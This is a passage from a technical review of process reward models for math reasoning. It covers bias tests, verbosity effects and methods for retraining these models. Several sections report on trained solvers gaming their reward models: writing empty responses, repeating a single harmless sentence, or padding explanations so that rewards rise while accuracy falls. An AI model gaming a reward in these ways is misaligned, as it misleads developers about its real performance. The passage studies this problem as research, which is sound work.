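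| Numbers changed | The question with packs of 7, then the original solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption | "24 − 9 = 15, assuming that Maya buys more than 10 packs" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | The solution alone | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The style edits barely changed the scores on average. The standard deviations for these edits are also small (0.02 to 0.08), so few individual scores can have risen or fallen much.

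The results for false assumptions are harder to interpret. GPT-4o checked that each edit contained the intended fault, and Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand only the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5. An assumption that doesn't harm the argument would rarely change the score that much, so it could stay in the data unnoticed. In their example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to the first step of a remainder problem, which is unfounded but need not affect the answer.

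This matters most for Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of a correct answer. Tiwari and colleagues used its last step score as the solution score. An unused assumption in the first step doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct, so a fall of 0.15 may be close to what a good value model should give. For Qwen's PRM they used the minimum step score, which drops as soon as one step gets a low score. The gap between 0.78 and 0.15 therefore reflects differences in both the models and the aggregation rules.

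Changing the numbers in the question is a fairer comparison, because it normally makes the old answer wrong and should lower both kinds of score. Qwen's average score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. But scores can't fall below 0, so Qwen's must have averaged at least 0.85 before the edit, while Skywork's could have started much lower. If Skywork's average was 0.5, a fall of 0.45 would take it almost to 0.

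Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs act more like "fluency detectors" than checkers of reasoning. None of the eight edits tests fluency directly, since the edited text reads as smoothly as the original. A direct test would make valid steps clumsy or ungrammatical and measure whether their scores fell. The conclusion also does not fit Qwen's PRM well, because a false assumption written in fluent English lowered its scores by 0.78.

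### Swapped questions

Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises swapped questions, with a peak in the score changes near −0.8, while Qwen's largely fails to detect them. This is inconsistent with their table of means, where Qwen's scores fell further than Skywork's (0.32 against 0.20).

The published standard deviation makes the conflict sharper. For any distribution, the share of values lying at least $k$ standard deviations below the mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$. Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a change of −0.8 is 2.4 standard deviations below the mean:

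$$\frac{1}{1+2.4^2} \approx 0.15$$

At most 15% of Skywork's scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, which is too few for reliable detection. Even if the two models are swapped in the table, the limit is only 35%.

A caption in the appendix has a similar problem, since it describes Qwen's PRM as missing false assumptions despite the mean fall of 0.78. The main text fits the mean better because it describes one cluster of changes at −1 and another near 0. If every change were exactly −1 or 0, the PRM would have caught 78% of the false assumptions.

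If the table is right, both PRMs respond too weakly to a swapped question. Skywork's score drops no more for a wrong question than for a missing one. Qwen's PRM distinguishes wrong questions from missing ones, and its small response to a missing question agrees with what Xu and colleagues found for other models. But its score drops much less for an unrelated question than for the right question with different numbers. This may be because changed numbers directly contradict the solution, as when the question gives packs of 7 and the first step multiplies by 6. A question about ropes shares no quantities with the pen solution, so it may contradict less of it.

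### The conflict over verbosity

In the CoLD experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that longer versions of the same steps scored higher, but in PRM-BiasBench, longer versions scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Tiwari and colleagues had already reported in a 2025 version of their work that PRMs are generally robust to changes in verbosity, unlike reward models for whole responses.

PRM-BiasBench has the advantage of including both shortened and lengthened versions. Any rewrite by GPT-4o may lower the score slightly, and comparing the two kinds of rewrite removes much of that effect. For Skywork, the longer versions scored 0.01 higher than the shorter ones. For Qwen, there was no difference to two decimal places.

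Different models could explain part of the conflict, since the main PRM in the CoLD experiments was the team's own. But both studies include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and the CoLD correction made it choose shorter solutions too. The correction can change which solution is chosen even if verbosity hardly affects the score, because Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring solution, however small the margin. If an original solution scores 0.981 and its padded copy scores 0.983, Best-of-N selects the padded copy because of a 0.002 difference.

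A ceiling on the scores explains the conflict better than the use of whole-solution scores, which can't explain it alone. If extra words raised every step score by at least 0.05, the minimum and the last score would rise by at least 0.05 too. If the verbosity test used the same originals as the test with changed numbers, Qwen's scores averaged at least 0.85 before the words were added and could have risen by no more than 0.15 on average. A preference for long steps would then be visible mainly in steps with middling scores, which neither study reports separately.

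The edits differ too, since Zheng and colleagues also lengthened steps by repeating them, which PRM-BiasBench doesn't do. Scoring both sets of edits with the same PRM and reporting the score changes for wrong steps separately would settle the matter.

The result from EST-PRM does not settle it, because Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and averaged the step scores.

### Rewards that rise without accuracy

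Tiwari and colleagues also found that text constructed to exploit a PRM can inflate its scores for flawed solutions, with Skywork's 1.5B model the most vulnerable. Their reinforcement learning runs are closer to normal use. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition with 30 problems a year. The training method, GRPO, samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, with the PRM supplying the only reward.

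With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%.

The flat accuracy is weak evidence by itself. These problems are so hard for a 1.5B solver that accuracy might have stayed flat even with a perfect reward, and there was no comparison run with answer checking. The reward is stronger evidence, because Skywork's score should estimate the chance of success, and 0.8 is at least 20 times too high for solutions that succeed at most 4% of the time.

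Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from style by rephrasing the trained solver's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The solver had not trained on these problems. If the higher scores had come from better reasoning, the rephrased solutions should have kept them.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
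| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395, and rephrasing took away 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style and the remaining 57% to content. The 57% may not all reflect better reasoning, because a rephrased solution can keep its layout, number of steps and approximate length, and any of these could still be raising the score.

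The 43% is also right only if rephrasing does not lower an ordinary solution's score. Rephrasing the untrained solver's solutions as well would test this. If their scores fell by 0.02, the amount by which Skywork's 7B PRM lowered scores on PRM-BiasBench, training would have added 0.149 through style instead of 0.169, and style's share would be 38%.

Rephrasing lowered the score about eight times as much after the solver was trained against it as it did on PRM-BiasBench. Part of the difference may come from the smaller PRM. The rest would come from the solver learning high-scoring wordings that ordinary solutions seldom contain. A test made only from ordinary solutions could easily miss such a cue.

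### Short and safe answers

When a solver was trained against Qwen's 7B PRM, its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to 0%. The solver had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The sentence contains no mistake, so a step checker is right to accept it. The problem is using the minimum step score as the whole reward, because a solution that makes no claims has no errors to lower that score. Giving zero reward to any response without a final answer would prevent this collapse, although the solver might then learn to write only a guess.

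This also happened with larger solvers and more than 30 problems. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three solvers with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on the harder problems from MATH, running each combination of solver and reward three times. When the reward came from a PRM trained on human labels, all three solvers learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which received a reward of about 0.65. Their unsupervised PRM had a milder effect on the general-purpose 7B solver, which learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For the equation $|2n-7|=3$, it set up the two cases and solved neither. Opening steps like this scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

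However, a rising PRM score can accompany real improvement. The two solvers specialised in mathematics completed training on the unsupervised PRM's scores without such a collapse, and the 7B solver reached 82.9% on MATH500, compared with 80.1% after training on checked answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues also looked for the cause of the different collapses by training another PRM as an ordinary classifier, with labels from the unsupervised PRM instead of human labels. With this PRM, the general-purpose solver wrote a complete solution as one long step instead of an empty response. This suggests that the kind of loophole a solver finds depends more on the pattern of the labels than on the training method.

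*Stop Summation* attributes the high scores for empty responses to the left-to-right design. When a PRM scores "Thank you." as a first step, it has no information about whether more steps will follow. Such a comment is harmless at the start of a solution, so it can score highly even when it is the whole response and therefore worthless.

*Stop Summation* also provides the clearest evidence that a solver can improve by training on a PRM's scores before it starts to exploit them. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM rewards alone raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with answer checking. The solver began to exploit the PRM at step 270. The published accuracies come from the best saved version of each solver, so a developer would have needed to recognise when to stop training.

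Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3% and kept training stable. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same code and the same share of checked answers, but found that the checks didn't reliably delay the collapse, which in one case came sooner with them. The two teams' PRMs have different base models, so the number of answer checks needed may depend on the PRM.

Less extreme changes can also lower accuracy. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trains the model URSA-8B on problems with images. The paper tests two ways of adding PRM scores to the reward for a right answer, averaged over the solution or applied step by step. Both gave lower test accuracy than the answer reward alone, and URSA-8B wrote shorter responses with fewer steps.

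The URSA team blames the PRM's training labels, which mark most steps after a first error as wrong. If this makes the PRM tend to score late steps lower, a solver can raise its average score by stopping sooner. The team describes the result as more "passive reasoning". This explanation is consistent with the shorter responses, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it included no PRM trained on labels without this pattern.

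Its remedy uses only the largest relative drop between neighbouring step scores. If the scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, the largest drop is (0.80 − 0.40)/0.80, or 50%. A right answer gets a reward of 1 if the drop stays below a threshold and somewhat less if it doesn't. A wrong answer always gets 0, so an empty response gets nothing, however highly the PRM scores it. A weaker incentive to be brief may remain, because fewer steps leave fewer chances for a drop. Training with this reward raised URSA-8B's average over six benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.2.

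### Training against a checker with known faults

Unlike these experiments, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true quality of each step during training. It used a task outside mathematics, in which a set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4B language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision and can score each explanation exactly.

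The team trained the model on the exact score and on degraded versions of it, and measured the exact score in every run. Before training, the team measured each version's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The exact score started at 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Exact score after training |
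|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Related features treated as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| No penalty for unnecessary features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The runs with the exact score serve as a control, which the AIME experiment lacks. They show that the solver could improve on this task, so the lower results elsewhere come from the faults in the reward.

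Without a penalty for unnecessary features, the solver padded its explanations. In one late example it cited eight features where three determined the decision. That run ended with a training reward of 0.940 on unseen rules, although the exact score had fallen to 0.667. With the decision-only reward, almost every response already had the right decision, so all the responses in a group usually got the same reward, and the solver learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

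For the same amount of misranking, rewards that were too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that were too low (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Rewards that are too high can reinforce a bad habit that the solver is able to learn, while rewards that are too low mostly withhold credit for good work. If this carries over to PRMs, accepting wrong steps is more harmful in training than rejecting correct ones.

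It is uncertain whether this carries over, because the degraded rewards are mostly simple programs, not trained classifiers, and the solvers had about 4 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment in ten runs with other software and model settings. The loss relative to training on the exact score was positive each time but smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original runs.

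Selection error would also be useful in PRM-BiasBench, since GRPO learns from score differences within a group. Suppose one PRM lowers the score of every corrupted solution by 0.15, and another lowers 15% of them by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both have a mean change of −0.15. The first ranks every original above its corrupted copy, so its selection error on these pairs is 0. The second ties on 85% of the pairs, so its selection error is 0.425. The benchmark already contains the pairs needed to calculate selection error.

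## Retraining on matched right and wrong steps

Developers can train a PRM to reduce its selection error directly. Agrawal and colleagues do this with PRISM, which trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution. One step is correct and the other is wrong, and the PRM learns to score the correct one higher. In their main experiments, they retrain Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepts most of the wrong steps in PRMBench.

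### What a shared beginning cancels out

After "4 × 6 = 24" in the pen problem, the correct step could be "24 − 9 = 15" and the wrong one "24 − 9 = 16". If their scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, the step-contrastive loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

The step-contrastive loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 if the correct step gets 1 and the wrong step gets 0, and rises to 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Cross-entropy treats each step separately. If the correct step scored 0.85 and the wrong step 0.80, cross-entropy would push the wrong step's score hard towards 0, while the step-contrastive loss would only widen the gap of 0.05.

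Suppose each score is the sum of a part $u$, which depends on the problem and the steps so far, and a part $v$, which depends on the new step. Then

$$r^+ - r^- = (u + v^+) - (u + v^-) = v^+ - v^-$$

Problem difficulty and step position are part of $u$, so they cancel. A PRM can't lower this loss by scoring easy problems or early steps higher, as it could with cross-entropy.

Because of the cancellation, the loss also does nothing to remove such a preference from a PRM that already has one. If Qwen's PRM scored every late step 0.1 too low, the error would not change the loss on any pair.

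Length and style are part of $v$ and don't cancel. If the wrong steps in the pairs tend to be longer, a PRM can lower the loss by scoring short steps higher. Agrawal and colleagues don't match the two steps in a pair on length or style. Step length only weakly predicts correctness in PRM800K, which supplies their human labels, but most of their pairs don't use a human label for the wrong step.

### Later steps as wrong next steps

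PRM800K contains alternative next steps with different labels, which gave Agrawal and colleagues about 26,000 pairs. They created more by marking later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations. After "4 × 6 = 24", for example, "The answer is 15" counts as wrong because the solver has not yet subtracted the 9 pens. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

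Agrawal and colleagues argue that these wrong steps are suitably hard to reject, because they are about the right problem and may even be true. Steps from other problems would be too easy to reject, and machine-written errors might contain wording that marks them as wrong.

But a true step marked wrong because it comes early may teach a PRM to judge order instead of validity. In the school problem, this method can mark "2 × 5 = 10 rulers" as a wrong first step only because the original solution starts with the pencils. Shihab and colleagues treat the same change of order as an edit that preserves the label. PRISM's description includes no check for steps that could come in either order.

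Later steps also bring back some of the positional information that the shared beginning removed. A step that starts with "The answer is", or uses a number that hasn't been calculated yet, probably comes from later in the solution. A PRM could reject it for that reason without checking the mathematics.

A strict marker might reject "The answer is 15" too, because the solution hasn't shown the subtraction. That reason doesn't apply to the rulers example, which needs no earlier step.

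PRMBench's categories offer a partial test. The table gives PRMScores for Qwen's PRM before retraining, after retraining on the human-labelled pairs, and after retraining on the larger set.

| Category | Before | Human-labelled pairs | With later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-circular logic | 55.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Non-redundancy | 49.1 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
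| Empirical soundness | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Deception resistance | 69.1 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Domain consistency | 66.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Step consistency | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Confidence invariance | 78.5 | 75.0 | 75.6 |

The largest gain is on circular logic, where the fault often lies in the order of the argument, while detection of contradictions between steps hardly improves. We would expect this if the objection were right, but training on the human-labelled pairs alone produces the same pattern and most of the gain, so the later steps can't be the main cause. Before retraining, Qwen's PRM rejected very few circular or redundant steps, so any training that made it stricter would probably help most in those categories.

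### A curriculum without the misranked pairs

Agrawal and colleagues sort the pairs by how well the starting PRM ranks them. Training begins with pairs in which the PRM scores the correct step at least 0.5 higher than the wrong one, and ends with pairs in which the gap is 0.1 to 0.2. They discard pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because they consider these too difficult to learn from reliably. Only about 12,000 of the 26,000 human-labelled pairs remain, and about 132,000 of the full set of 220,000.

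This filter may remove the most useful examples for correcting a shortcut. A PRM that favors wordy steps might score the wrong step "Maya gives away 9 of her 24 pens, which leaves 16" above the correct step "24 − 9 = 15". Training on that pair would counter the bias, but the filter would discard it. The published comparison of training with and without the curriculum uses the same filtered pairs, so it doesn't measure the filter's effect. The order of training made little difference, raising the PRMScore from 67.0 to 67.3 on the smaller set.

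### Fewer wrong steps accepted, more correct steps rejected

| Training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, no retraining | 69.3 | 4.6 | 65.5 |
| Cross-entropy, with later steps | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| Step-contrastive, human-labelled pairs | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

Training with cross-entropy on the larger set changed little, so the new loss matters as well as the new data. Of 100 PRMBench steps, about 16 of them wrong, the original PRM would accept 11 wrong steps and reject 4 correct ones. PRISM would accept 7 or 8 wrong steps and reject 11 correct ones, so it makes more mistakes overall but fewer of the kind that Agrawal and colleagues consider harmful.

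Raising the original PRM's threshold would also make it accept fewer wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the two error rates across a range of thresholds, and PRISM had the better trade-off.

The improvement on PRMBench's planted errors didn't carry over to F1 on the natural errors in ProcessBench. After the third round of the curriculum, the last with published ProcessBench results, the PRM located 65.6% of the errors on average, up from 61.9%. But it accepted only 80.3% of the error-free solutions, down from 89.1%, and average F1 fell from about 73 to 72. These averages assume that two columns of the published Omni-MATH results are swapped, since the F1 scores only make sense that way.

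### The ceiling on Best-of-N

To explain why accepting wrong work is so harmful, Agrawal and colleagues analyse a PRM that either accepts or rejects each whole solution. Best-of-N then picks one of the accepted solutions at random. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and $a$ the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, the accepted pool contains correct and wrong solutions in the proportions $p$ and $(1-p)a$. With enough samples, at least one solution is almost certain to be in the pool, so the chance of picking a correct one approaches

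$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)a}$$

More samples can't raise accuracy above this ceiling. When $p$ is 0.5, the ceiling is $1/(1+a)$, which is 0.59 for $a = 0.69$ and 0.68 for $a = 0.47$. These two values of $a$ are only illustrative, because they are rates for PRMBench steps and the formula uses rates for whole solutions.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions merely slows the search. This holds if the PRM never accepts a wrong one. If it does, and also rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones, the ceiling becomes

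$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

Setting $b$ to 0.05 for the original PRM and 0.13 for PRISM gives ceilings of 0.58 and 0.65. The extra false alarms remove about a fifth of the improvement.

The ceiling also depends on ties between accepted solutions, which are rare with continuous scores. If every correct solution scored 0.95 and every wrong one 0.80, a threshold of 0.5 would accept them all, so $a$ would be 1, but best-of-N would still pick a correct solution every time.

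The Best-of-N experiments use yet another rule, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. If half the solutions are right and the wrong ones are spread over several answers, the right answer wins even when all the scores are equal, so the ceiling can't explain these results.

With this rule, Agrawal and colleagues report gains over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B of up to 33% in Best-of-N and up to 22% in guided decoding, where the PRM chooses which partial solutions to continue. They plot the accuracies but don't list the values, and they don't specify whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases. The tests cover 100 problems from MATH500, the 2024 AIME and a set of programming tasks. On 100 problems, a few lucky choices can change accuracy by several points, so the maximum gains are weak evidence of the typical gain.

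In reinforcement learning with a 1.5B solver, replacing Qwen's PRM with PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH500. Accuracy fell slightly on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The results don't include the solver's accuracy before training, so PRISM may have improved the solver or only harmed it less than Qwen's PRM did. The latter is plausible because Tiwari and colleagues saw a solver's accuracy fall to zero when they trained it against Qwen's PRM.

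### Naming the error before scoring the step

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, keep the cross-entropy loss but change what the model predicts. Their PathFinder-PRM first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, and then uses both predictions to score the step. After "4 × 6 = 24" in the pen problem, the labels would look like this:

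| Next step | Mathematics | Consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 − 9 = 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 is an even number | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 − 9 = 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 + 9 = 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The addition in the last step is correct, but the step contradicts the question. The remark about even numbers is true but gets 0 for correctness, because that label also requires a step to be useful. PathFinder's final score therefore measures more than validity.

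About 345,000 of the 400,000 training solutions come from PRM800K. Pala and colleagues converted its positive and neutral labels directly and used a 32-billion-parameter language model to classify the errors in steps that people had marked wrong. The other 55,000 solutions have Monte Carlo labels, and the team kept the language model's labels only where they agreed with the Monte Carlo labels, much as in the Qwen team's consensus filtering. A single judgment from a language model can be unreliable. In a blind check of 788 steps labeled by a different model, Rahman and colleagues agreed with 76% of the labels from single checks and 89% of those from a vote over repeated checks.

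PathFinder processes each step twice. On the first pass, it fills in the mathematics and consistency labels at the same time, so that neither affects the other. The second pass includes those labels as text, and the step's score is the probability of a positive correctness label.

This design may make shortcuts less useful. A late position might suggest that a step is wrong, but it gives little help in telling a calculation error from a contradiction. The design doesn't remove any particular cue, though, because a model could still use length or position to predict all three labels.

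To measure the effect, Pala and colleagues trained versions that predicted a single error label, or none, before the score.

| Model | PRMScore | ProcessBench F1 | Guided search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathFinder, all data | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One error label | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| No error labels | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |
| PathFinder, PRM800K only | 65.0 | 65.2 | 46.9 |
| No error labels, PRM800K only | 64.4 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
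| Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |

(The paper lists an F1 of 58.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K, but its four scores average 56.5.)

When trained on PRM800K alone, PathFinder beats the Qwen team's PRM by 8.7 points on ProcessBench. PathFinder without error labels beats the same PRM by 8.4 points, so almost all of the lead must come from other differences, such as the treatment of neutral steps or the amount of data. When PathFinder is trained on the full data, the error labels add 1.9 points on ProcessBench and 2.8 on PRMBench. These gains are more convincing, although each comparison seems to use one training run per version.

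PathFinder's lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in guided search is doubtful. It depends on one of the six test sets, College MATH, where PathFinder scores 55.0% and Qwen's PRM scores 39.0%. On the other five, Qwen's PRM is ahead by 1.4 points on average. All the versions that Pala and colleagues trained score at least 53.5% on College MATH, while every other PRM scores 41% or less. They took the other PRMs' results from an earlier paper, so the gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the questions or the marking than from a real advantage shared by all their versions.

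### Training on planted errors

Planted errors allow closer matching than PRISM's pairs, because the wrong step can be a small edit of the correct one. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a second language model to write these edits. This generator gets a reward of 1 if the edited step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each mistake.

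An automatic check requires each edited step to have between half and twice as many tokens as the original and to share most of its characters. Symbolic and numerical tests then confirm that the edited step is wrong.

The competition should also remove some cues that a fixed set of errors would leave in place. If the PRM started to reject long steps, the generator would get more reward for writing short errors. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated two probabilities, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their unweighted average even though the two cases weren't equally likely.

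The correct training steps all come from reference solutions, while the wrong ones all come from the generator. The PRM never trains on a reworded correct step with a positive label, so it could still learn to give low scores to edited text whether or not it is correct.

Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four solvers on five test sets, and report an average gain of 3.4 points over an earlier PRM trained on labels from tree search. Averaging the individual results gives a gain of about 2.3 points. For Gemma-3-27B, the published averages differ by 12.6 points, even though the gap on any one set is at most 6.4. A baseline with fixed hard negatives scored 3.3 and 5.6 points below the new PRM on the two solvers it was tested with, which supports using errors that adapt during training.

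The reinforcement learning results include the model's accuracy before training, which PRISM's results lack. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8% with the new PRM as the reward, compared with 80.0% when the reward came from checking answers. The PRM still accepted some steps that applied theorems outside their conditions, such as using an inequality for concave functions on a function that isn't concave.

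Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant errors in solutions written in formal logic, then translate the solutions into ordinary language. They change one step, use a prover to check that the new step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and recalculate everything after it. The correct and wrong versions share names and background and go through the same translation, so a reward model is less likely to learn authorship as a cue than with Juneja and colleagues' data. The errors aren't obvious, since GPT-4o located the first one in only 16% of a sample and GPT-5 in 57.5%.

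Replacing the untrained model with the trained PRM as the Best-of-8 scorer raised average accuracy on seven logic benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best existing PRMs in the two families reached 57.5% and 61.0%, respectively, so the lead for Qwen is only half a point. On ProcessBench, training on 20,000 examples raised the Llama model's F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, still below Math-Shepherd's 31.5.

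Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, plant errors that a calculator would miss. They might replace a car's final speed with its initial speed, then recalculate the result so that the arithmetic and units are right. Their training set has 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong ones, and the loss is zero once the correct step leads by 0.5:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; 0.5 - (r^+ - r^-)\right)$$

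Both steps in a pair use the same structured format, so the PRM can't use format or arithmetic to identify the wrong one. It has to distinguish the steps by whether they use the right quantity or formula.

### Tests with edits that isolate a cue

The published evaluations of PRISM, PathFinder, the adversarially trained PRM and Chi and Wang's PRM use benchmark scores, accuracy in search or training, and individual examples. None measures how much a PRM's score changes when only a step's length, wording or order changes.

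The most useful test differs between methods. For PRISM, the test would reorder independent steps in correct solutions and compare how much the scores drop before and after retraining. If they drop more after retraining, the PRM probably learned a fixed order from the later steps. For the adversarially trained PRM, the test would reword correct steps and check for new false alarms. For PathFinder, it would vary length and position and report results separately for the two error labels and the final score.

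*RelPRM* (2026) also includes label-preserving edits in training, for reasoning about images. Its training objectives require a step's score to change when an edit changes whether the step is true, and to stay stable when it doesn't. A control model is trained on the same labels and paired inputs without these objectives, to separate their effect from that of the extra data.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests a similar idea on models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the same behaviour gets different scores under different wordings of the instruction. The penalty made scores more consistent and more accurate under all three ways of rewriting the instructions. The gain in accuracy matters because a model could avoid the penalty by giving everything the same score.
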